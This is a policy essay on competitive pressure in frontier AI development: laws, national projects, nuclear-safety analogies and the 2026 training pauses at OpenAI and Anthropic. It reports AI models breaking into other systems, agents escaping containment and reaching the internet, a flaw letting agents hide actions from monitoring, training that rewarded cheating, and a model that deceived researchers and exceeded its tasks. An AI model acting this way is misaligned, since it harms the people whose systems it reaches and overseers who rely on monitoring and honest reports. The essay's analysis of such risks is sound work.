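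California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The developers decide how strict the framework is, and they can change it if they publish their reasons. A company could therefore include a clause that makes its commitments depend on what rivals do, and invoke that clause without breaking the law. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about ten minutes of Anthropic's expected revenue for 2026. New York and Illinois have adopted their own requirements, and New York's take effect in January 2027.

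Anthropic has a separate framework for complying with SB 53. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin calls that framework weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy and objects that it has no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. Internal use matters most in a race to automate AI research, because a company can gain a lead from a model it never sells.

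In his November essay, Amodei proposes a stronger law, with outside evaluators inside each company, speed limits to prevent fully automated self-improvement, and rules on the general pace of AI development. Hours after he published it, Altman and Brockman called for common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, InfoCom reports. Companies would have to prove their safeguards were adequate before a model crossed a set level, so those that took more precautions would no longer be at a disadvantage.

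Altman and Brockman left open who would enforce the limits. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that laboratories' scores are hard to compare. Outsiders also can't check the scores OpenAI has published. A company could therefore meet the common limit by its own measurements while its rivals believed it was cheating.

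A federal law could also replace stricter state laws. A draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of state law, and thezvi doubted that it was clearly better than no bill. Amodei now presents his proposals as a minimum and opposes broadly overriding state laws. He still opposes a halt, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. No American law can bind a Chinese developer that sells only in China, so a company could still cite Chinese competition as a reason to weaken its safety commitments.

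## Whether states race more carefully than companies

Some people in Washington think the American government should respond to Chinese competition by racing too. The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wants Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wants AI equipment to get a DX rating, the top priority for American defence orders, which suppliers must fill first. Neither measure concerns safety. All 12 commissioners approved the report, but it contained 31 other recommendations, so the vote doesn't show how strongly each of them supported this one.

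Axios (2025) asked Michael Kuiken, who had proposed the programme to his fellow commissioners, about the danger of people losing control of AGI. He accepted that there were risks, but said he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese one. His answer didn't address how anyone would keep AGI under control. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, said the retreat from regulation didn't concern him yet, and that he would worry more if Americans were complacent while China surged ahead.

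### What a state can lose

A company that loses the race may lose its customers and its investors' money, but its owners and staff still live in much the same country. A government that loses to a dominant rival may lose its independence. A state's enmity, in the terms of the basic race model, is therefore likely to be higher than a company's, which gives it a reason to do less safety work.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman give an example in which American leaders think there is a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they hold back. The leaders consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so they build it. The table splits up the 20% by assuming that a Chinese project would be as likely to get out of control as an American one.

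| | Loss of control | Chinese dominance | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States builds it | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| The United States holds back | 2% | 18% | 20% |

If American leaders built the AI system, they would halve the chance of an outcome they find intolerable but make a loss of control five times as likely. Most of the people exposed to that extra risk live in neither the United States nor the rival country. An American company would find the same choice much harder to justify if its rival were another American company.

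Armed forces may also want abilities that a company would treat as hazards. OpenAI's rules require more safeguards before the release of a model that is very good at hacking. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that governments wouldn't keep a promise to halt development when a model showed such abilities, because their militaries want them.

Katzke and Futerman reply that the assumptions that would lead states to race also make racing too dangerous. AI could give one state a decisive military advantage only if it improved very suddenly, since rivals would otherwise keep up or intervene. Sudden improvement would leave little time to work out how to control the AI, and an AI that could defeat any army could also defeat the army of the state that owned it. They conclude that each state would choose not to race if it trusted the other not to.

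On the reading that fits this argument, their payoffs for each state are 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. A state should then hold back whenever it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will. But this conclusion depends heavily on the low payoff for racing alone. If leaders thought they could win safely and valued racing alone at 12, they would race even against a rival that had stopped. Kuiken's answer suggests that a government can believe winning would bring a decisive advantage without believing that racing is dangerous.

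### Merging the racers

A national project could merge companies that now compete, and in the race models, racers usually take fewer risks when there are fewer of them. But *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, finds it unclear whether a merger would make the wider race less intense. Teams inside the project might still compete with each other. A merger would also remove the reasons rival companies have to examine one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Chinese leaders might respond by merging their own companies and speeding up.

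A national project might also be harder to pause. If Congress had created it to beat China, a director who asked for six more months of testing would be questioning the project's purpose. Forethought raises this problem for the period between human-level AI and superintelligence, when a pause would be most valuable.

The researchers' best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, though they stress that the question is very uncertain. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who puts it much higher should care more about ending the race between companies and less about how they share power. Merging companies probably reduces the pressure to cut safety work that comes from competition within a country, but it may increase the pressure that comes from competition between countries.

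### Secrecy and outside review

Companies keep secrets, but they have to sell products. Customers found the faults in Bing's chatbot within days, and former employees can talk to journalists. A government can classify its project and prosecute staff who talk. Katzke and Futerman expect a state racing to superintelligence to work quickly, in secret and without public input. That secrecy would hide the project from citizens better than from rivals, because a project of this size would use too much electricity and equipment, and too many researchers, for Chinese intelligence to miss.

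Government security could stop thieves from stealing a dangerous model, which counts in a state's favour. Forethought expects a single project to be harder to steal from but to attract more determined thieves.

American nuclear weapons production shows the danger of letting a government inspect itself. For decades, the same agency ran plutonium production and decided how safely to do it, first the Atomic Energy Commission and later the Department of Energy. In December 1949, the Hanford plant in Washington state deliberately released radioactive iodine into the air in an experiment to help detect Soviet plutonium production. Nearby residents didn't learn of it until 1986. In 1989, federal agents raided Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for bombs. Rockwell, which ran the plant, later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid an $18.5 million fine.

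The year before the raid, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to watch the plants from outside, though the board can only advise the department. The board describes major accidents in the weapons complex as rare. Much of the harm came from slow contamination, which officials could ignore for years because few outsiders knew about it.

### The Navy's reactors

The US Navy's reactors have a far better record, although the Navy built them during the same arms race. Hyman Rickover, then a captain, led the small group of officers who started the programme in 1946. Krahn recounts in *Naval Reactors (NR)* that the programme had a power reactor running within seven years. No American naval reactor is known to have melted down. The Soviet submarine K-19, by contrast, went to sea without a backup cooling system, and a leak in 1961 killed eight of its crew within weeks.

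NASA (2003) found that Naval Reactors, the office Rickover created, had total responsibility for the Navy's reactors, including their safety, from design to maintenance. It therefore largely regulated itself, as the weapons plants did, so outside review doesn't explain why the Navy did better. Yang, in *How Hyman Rickover Built the Nuclear Navy*, credits the office's technical competence and authority.

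Rickover used that authority even when it caused delays. In 1954 a steam pipe burst on Nautilus, the first nuclear submarine, and turned out to be the wrong kind. Nobody could be sure where else the shipyard had used the same kind, so he had thousands of feet of piping replaced. The director of Naval Reactors now serves for eight years, according to a Department of Energy (2003) transcript. That is long enough to still be in charge when hurried work fails. The Navy's own sailors also live close to its reactors, whereas waste from the weapons plants mostly reached outsiders.

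Rickover's methods may not suit AI. Bell (2005) argued that they could never have worked for the Space Shuttle, because such rigid rules would have wrecked the crewed space programme. Rickover mostly kept to one type of reactor and improved it gradually, whereas AI developers replace their models every few months and don't fully understand them.

Another Navy programme, SUBSAFE, may be easier to copy. The Navy started it after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. Eccles (2014) describes how it splits the power to certify a submarine among the manager of the shipbuilding programme and two independent authorities, one for engineering and one for safety and quality, so the person with the deadline can't approve the submarine alone. At Google in 2023, by contrast, the manager of the people reviewing Bard could reportedly remove their recommendation against launching it.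 An AI developer could divide authority as the Navy does even without a settled design.

The Navy's record shows that a state can be careful during an arms race, but it isn't evidence that states generally are. The same government, facing the same enemy, was less careful at its weapons plants.

### Liability and the power to stop

A company that harms people may face lawsuits large enough to ruin it, which gives its owners a reason to pay for safety work. Governments are harder to sue. People living downwind of nuclear tests in Nevada won a case against the United States in 1984, but an appeals court reversed the ruling three years later because the law protects the government from suits over such policy choices. Congress offered compensation in 1990. The threat of lawsuits should therefore make companies more careful than governments, but only about disasters that leave victims able to sue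 and a company able to pay, so it does little to prevent one that would kill everyone.

Governments have much more power than companies to stop other developers. Anthropic can pause only its own work, but the United States could require every American developer to pause at once and offer China the same terms. A government that ran its own project would lose some of this advantage, because the officials ordering a pause would be halting their own work. Congress or the courts might intervene, but Katzke and Futerman fear that the few people controlling a superintelligent AI would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country as well as over foreign armies.

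In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that tries to gain dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Those rivals might pay an insider to tamper with the training data, hack a data centre's cooling system or, if that failed, bomb the building. A state could bury its data centres, but construction might take three to five times as long, and the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars.

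Such a threat gives governments a reason to show that their projects are safe, since a rival may attack any project it thinks is too dangerous. The three authors therefore recommend more openness about data centres. But the threat could also make a race more reckless, because a government that expected an attack in a year would have a reason to finish before then and might skip tests to do so.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that sabotage is a reliable check. They are unsure whether cyberattacks would be enough, and they find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing apparently harmless research. They think a government might take that risk if it could see that its rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion, but by then an attack might come too late.

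### What the two governments are doing

The Genesis Mission, which Donald Trump launched in November 2025, is the closest thing the United States has to a national AI project. In his order, Trump compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. But the Department of Energy runs the mission and is supposed to use AI, along with the national laboratories' data and supercomputers, to speed up scientific research, which is a different goal from racing to build superintelligence.

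Trump has nevertheless refused to slow private developers down. He told AI leaders that slowing down was too risky for American laboratories, mainly because he feared China would get ahead, NDTV reported. On 29 September 2026, he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". The accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

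In October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Gizmodo. The force could inspect AI companies or urge them to move faster, depending on its powers and instructions.

American policy has not consistently favoured speed either. Rendall and colleagues note that the administration has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, an odd choice for a government determined to win a race to superintelligence. They add that in early 2025 its cuts to the federal workforce targeted most of the government's AI specialists, including those working on safety. Losing them would make the government worse at both racing and regulating.

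China regulates its AI companies more tightly than the United States does, though mostly to prevent other dangers. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the public have had to assess the security of any that could influence public opinion and register their algorithms with the government. Rules on AI services that imitate people took effect in July 2026, according to the South China Morning Post. The 2023 rules don't apply to models that a company keeps to itself, so they wouldn't cover a model that was secretly automating AI research.

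Chinese developers are also in a hurry. Ten of them launched 16 models in September 2026, according to a count by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that NDTV cites. By NDTV's own count, the leading American laboratories launched or updated at least 10 to 12. Neither count measures how well the companies tested their models. In the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 index, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba all received safety grades in the D range, but so did Meta and xAI. These grades provide little evidence that tighter state control had made Chinese companies more careful about catastrophic risks.

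Governments can share some safety research even while they compete. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", Reuters reported. Talks don't limit what developers may build, but they could help both countries build it more safely. Rendall and colleagues recall that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Neither country wanted the other to lose control of its weapons. The United States and China have a similar reason to cooperate, since neither would gain if the other lost control of its AI.

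### When a government pushes private developers

Even a national project would probably rely on private companies. Kuiken told Axios that the programme would have to work through contracts with them, as the Manhattan Project and Apollo had. This could add a government's fear of defeat to the companies' desire for profit, and make it harder to hold either the government or the companies responsible.

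Rocky Flats had this problem. After the raid, Rockwell sued the Department of Energy, arguing that it could not fulfil its contract without breaking environmental law. Rockwell had an interest in blaming its customer. But if a government pays a company to hurry and promises to cover its losses, the company has less to fear from a lawsuit, and the government may itself be immune from lawsuits.

A government can also press a company to drop limits on how its models are used. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to give up its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The dispute was about military use of finished models, not how long Anthropic tested them, but a government could put the same pressure on a company that delayed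 a model to test it further.

The same powers could support safety work. A contract could require and pay for ten weeks of testing, so that a careful company would lose nothing by waiting. A DX rating could give chip orders for safety experiments priority over other orders.

Forethought suggests another arrangement, in which several companies keep competing but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. The government could still stop every company but wouldn't be a competitor itself. Whether this led to more safety work would depend on what the body's officials were told to prioritize, and an administration that wanted above all to beat China could tell them to approve everything.

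## Building a lead and spending it on safety

When no government makes every developer wait, a careful developer can try to gain time for safety work by getting ahead. It races until its AI becomes dangerous, then slows down and uses its lead to work on alignment and security while its rivals catch up. People who favour this plan accept the initial racing because they think a careful leader is the best anyone can hope for if the others won't stop. The plan's success depends largely on how long the lead is, and in 2026 leads were short.

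### The plan in its best form

Aschenbrenner argued for a safety margin in *Situational Awareness* because he thought evenly matched racers would have no time to spare for safety. He thought a lead of two years instead of two months could decide whether superintelligence stayed under control, because a country with the longer lead could put part of its effort into alignment during an intelligence explosion and still finish first.

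*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, depicts such a decision. An American company a few months ahead of its Chinese rival finds signs that its best model is working against it. In one ending the company carries on, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other it shuts the model down, goes back to a weaker one and builds successors whose reasoning people can read. It can slow down partly because the American government forces the trailing American companies to give it most of their computing power, which helps it keep its lead as much as its own speed does. The forecasters did not offer this ending as a recommendation.

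Anthropic's founding argument overlaps with this plan but isn't the same. Amodei thinks the danger of AI depends on how developers build it, rather than being a fixed chance of disaster, so a careful company can make the whole industry safer by publishing its methods and setting an example. He denies that this means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". But he also writes that a company's example has more effect when the company is ahead, and that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Anthropic therefore treats a lead as something it can spend, whatever its reasons for building one.

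For lead-then-slow to work, five things have to be true:

1. The lead is long enough for useful safety work.
2. The leader knows roughly how long it is.
3. Nobody steals the leader's model.
4. Extra time makes the AI safer.
5. The leader actually slows down.

Nobody knows exactly how long a lead is, because companies hide their best models. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei saying that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. thezvi thinks the American lead over China is larger, but the May estimate that Chan and colleagues cite put open models, many of them Chinese, only four months behind. A company with a four-month lead that paused for a year would be behind for the last eight months.

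Leads may also be getting shorter. METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If its rivals sped up as much, they would need about half as long to close the same gap in ability.

Amodei is more confident, though only recently, that extra time can make AI safer. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time couldn't deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree. Studying their alignment would have been like doing experiments on bacteria to understand human psychology. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he would use the extra time to improve day-to-day operations, alignment,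 testing and interpretability (looking inside models to see why they behave as they do). If he is right, a developer should save its lead until its models are powerful enough to be worth studying.

### What a lead would buy

Gan's model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives a rough estimate of the benefit. Each month of safety research adds 0.086 units of safety knowledge, and each unit divides the hazard at every later stage by e, about 2.7. A pause of m months therefore multiplies the hazard a company still faces by e^(−0.086m).

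Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, reported in 2026 that models reaching first place on its capabilities index had held it for a median of seven weeks. A company that used a lead of that length for safety work would remove about 13% of the remaining hazard. A four-month lead would remove about 29%, and a one-year lead about 64%. Seven weeks may understate how far ahead companies are, since a model can lose first place to its own developer's next model, and the index doesn't include unreleased models.

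These percentages leave out the danger during the pause. A company that stops making its AI more capable usually keeps using the AI it has, which could escape control during the safety work. The next table, calculated from Gan's formulas for an 18-month race, shows how much of the remaining hazard a pause would remove after counting that danger.

| Length of pause | Ignoring danger during the pause | Pausing at the start | Pausing in month 15 |
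|---|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks | 13% | 13% | 5% |
| Four months | 29% | 29% | 12% |
| One year | 64% | 63% | 26% |

At the start of the race, the company's AI is still fairly safe, adding about 0.2% of hazard for each month the company pauses. By month 15 it adds about 5% a month, which offsets more than half the benefit of pausing. From about month 16, a pause of any length adds more danger than it removes.

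A company could avoid much of this danger by switching off its most capable model during the pause, as the company in *AI 2027* does. But its safety researchers would then lose the model they most needed to study. Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the race, because an AI that outperforms human scientists and is still under control could help make its successors safe. If the danger continued after the race, a late pause would look better.

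Nobody has measured how fast safety knowledge grows. Gan set his growth rate to match an assumed benefit from a year's pause, so the figures for a year are little more than that assumption. He also keeps the rate constant, although researchers may learn faster from stronger models, as Amodei believes. But they would have to learn more than seven times as fast as Gan assumes for seven weeks to be worth as much as his year-long pause.

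A company that pauses alone reduces only the danger from its own AI. Suppose one of Gan's three companies paused for four months at the start, while its rivals kept their pace and learned nothing from its safety work. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 71%, compared with about 63% if all three paused. With a year's pause, it would fall to 67% if one company paused and 40% if all three did. The company that paused alone would also have used up its lead, so from then on it would face the same pressure to hurry as its rivals.

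### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei asked the whole industry to improve its models more slowly than it could. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents, more capable but no better behaved, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

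He proposed three steps, which didn't have to happen strictly in order. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law made this difficult. Finally, democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian states, as far as they could verify it. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

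Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for alignment. By his estimate of the gaps between companies, none has a lead that long. Even if the United States used up its whole lead over China, it would gain a year at most. The essay therefore argues more for slowing down together than for building a lead and then slowing down. Amodei says coordinated pacing would let companies do alignment work without giving up their commercial advantage or America's lead.

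Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support, and that Altman said OpenAI would let in evaluators too. Altman added that pacing did not mean stopping and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", as quoted in The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. He didn't think companies needed to wait for a new law or an antitrust exemption. OpenAI had begun writing a safety case, an explicit argument that the work will be safe, before training runs that it expected to make its models much more capable.

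Governments were less receptive. Trump rejected a slowdown, and the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The evaluators have also had less freedom than Amodei suggested. thezvi credits both companies with letting the evaluators in, but says they haven't had an employee's full access because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

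### What the companies gave up in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work or held back models several times that year, mostly because something had gone wrong.

| Step | Time given up | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos, February to June | about four months | Anthropic's own decision |
| Anthropic stops changing its training tasks, April | about a month | some tasks rewarded cheating |
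| OpenAI pauses some training, August | two weeks | the Hugging Face break-in and a new model's hacking ability |
| Anthropic halts outside hacking tests and pauses riskier training, summer | several weeks | its own models' break-ins |
| OpenAI pauses training, tests and tool use, 20 September to 1 October | 11 days | a model reached the internet |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | about two and a half to seven weeks | poor results in internal tests |
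| Anthropic delays its next large training run, November to January | at least six weeks | a higher safety standard |

The periods can't simply be added up, because different steps stopped different work. They are also far shorter than the year or two that Amodei wanted.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's two-week pause in August covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on the latest models it meant to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company used the time to strengthen its research environments and have people attack them to find weaknesses. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, and OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it restarted that run on 28 August. The company said the stricter security had caused "significant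 costs and delays" to its research.

Altman said that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. But OpenAI had little choice, because its models had just attacked another company without its noticing, and another break-in could have brought lawsuits and tighter regulation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* reported that more than 1,000 people in the technology industry had signed a petition asking the American government to support a coordinated slowdown. A company with no interest in preventing a catastrophe might also have stopped in those circumstances.

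Anthropic was pausing some of its own work at about the same time, but the companies had no agreement to do so. Each was responding to its own models' break-ins. The overlap made it easier for both to hold back, because neither was pausing while the other continued at full speed. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, so the pause didn't keep its best model off the market for long.

The September pause was broader and shorter. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The agents had escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to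 The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. They had also found a previously unknown security flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool.

This is the best evidence from 2026 that a short pause can improve safety to some extent. If the learning rate in Gan's calibration applied, 11 days would remove only about 3% of the future hazard, but a company with easily fixed security gaps can do a lot in 11 days by fixing them. It is less clear whether OpenAI found enough of them. Three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, published weaknesses they had found in an earlier review, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified this.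 Better containment also doesn't keep a model from trying to escape, which is a much harder problem and would probably take longer to solve.

OpenAI's rivals did not wait, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's incident. Altman and Brockman later wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost", but they gave no figure. OpenAI kept selling products throughout the pause and launched two other GPT-6 models in late September.

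OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. In tests, the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at staying within what users had authorised or at telling them what it had done. Anthropic released two new models on 9 November. On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in place of GPT-6.1, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported.

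Shelving the model is good evidence that tests can still stop a launch at a company under heavy competition. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would give up a lead for safety, because businesses don't want to buy a model that misleads them about its work. OpenAI also already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, so it lost only an upgrade. As with its plan for GPT-4o, having an older model to fall back on made it easier to hold back the new one.

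### Anthropic's held-back model and delayed training

The clearest case of a company giving up part of a lead for safety is Anthropic's handling of Mythos. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is his own account, written months later. But four months is a long time for companies this close together, and the delay is hard to explain as marketing if Anthropic said so little at the time about the lead it was losing.

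But a company can hold back a release without slowing development, because it can use the model privately to help build the next one. Anthropic gave up sales and some of its commercial lead, but its researchers need not have lost any time, so the 29% reduction that Gan's numbers imply for a four-month pause doesn't apply. Holding back a release helps a great deal if the main danger is criminals misusing the model, but it may do very little if the danger is that AI speeds up AI research until nobody can control it.

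Anthropic's latest delay is closer to a real pause in development. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had moved pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model acquires most of its basic abilities. He said no incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

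The company is using much of the delay to protect its models against theft, which the lead-then-slow strategy requires. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and begun replacing outside software with its own. It is moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, in addition to dozens it had already moved, many from teams that had been making models more capable. Before adopting major new training methods, it is also checking whether they would make models harder to monitor.

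Stopping all capability work for six weeks would remove about 11% of the hazard ahead of Anthropic. But smaller-scale research continues and will make up for part of the delay, as Amodei concedes in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Chips and new methods may also accumulate in the meantime, allowing Anthropic to move faster in January.

Tech Trenches is scornful of the announcement and objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. The complaint is fair, but there is some independent reason to believe in the delay. Anthropic had already disclosed in its stock market filing on 26 October that it had chosen to put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month". A false statement there could have had legal consequences, as Tech Trenches acknowledges. In the same filing, Anthropic warned investors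 that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

Anthropic's shares closed almost 16% higher on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, but they didn't seem to think it would be ruinous.

Anthropic was about level with OpenAI in November, so by delaying it risked falling behind. Neither the lead-then-slow plan nor the lead condition in Anthropic's own policy required it to take that risk. OpenAI had resumed its frontier training two months earlier. In a statement on 30 November, published hours after Amodei's, it called for shared standards but didn't announce a matching delay.

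Amodei also announced that when a model advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it to make later models more capable. Alignment, security and other safety work are exempt. The rule is aimed at the feedback loop that could turn a small lead into dominance. It probably won't slow Anthropic much, because staff can use the previous model during those two weeks and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work. Amodei calls the wait an experiment. He wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, in which case no developer would have to give up any of its lead by waiting.

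### Whether seeking a lead speeds everyone up

A company has to race to get a lead, and its rivals respond by speeding up. Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field. The harm could easily exceed the benefit. Suppose a careful company enters the race, and the extra competition makes its reckless rivals build powerful AI six months sooner. The company is four months ahead of them. If it spends that whole lead on safety, it finishes level with its rivals, and powerful AI still arrives six months sooner than it would have without the company.

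A rival that distrusts the leader may also keep going when the leader slows down. A Chinese official who agreed with the *Global Times* would see an American slowdown combined with stricter chip controls as an effort to keep China permanently behind. Amodei does want to keep those controls while asking for cooperation on safety. The official would have good reason to treat the pause as a chance to catch up.

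Amodei's best reply is that researchers can learn more about safety in a month with today's models than they could have in an earlier month. In the example, if they learn three times as much, the four late months are worth 12 early ones, two more than the ten that the company used up by hurrying. This is a strong reply to anyone who simply counts months. But the careful company's rivals also lost six months and spent no late months on safety, so the benefit depends on whether they adopt what the company learns.

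Amodei would add that those rivals would have built powerful AI anyway, and that a leading company can pull them towards better practices. He acknowledges in a footnote that a company that isn't in the lead can do this too, though less effectively. thezvi takes that as a reason not to race for first place, especially since he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. A company just behind the leader could publish the same safety research and press for the same laws while doing less to speed up the field. But it would have less influence over its rivals, and no lead to use for safety work if its own models turned out to be dangerous.

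The plan also depends on the leader recognising when to slow down. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI couldn't be built safely. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks AI can be built safely, or why Anthropic would notice if he were wrong. The objection is serious because Anthropic missed a break-in by one of its own models for about seven months. If a leader waits for clear signs of danger before spending its lead, another company might see them first, as happened to OpenAI in July.
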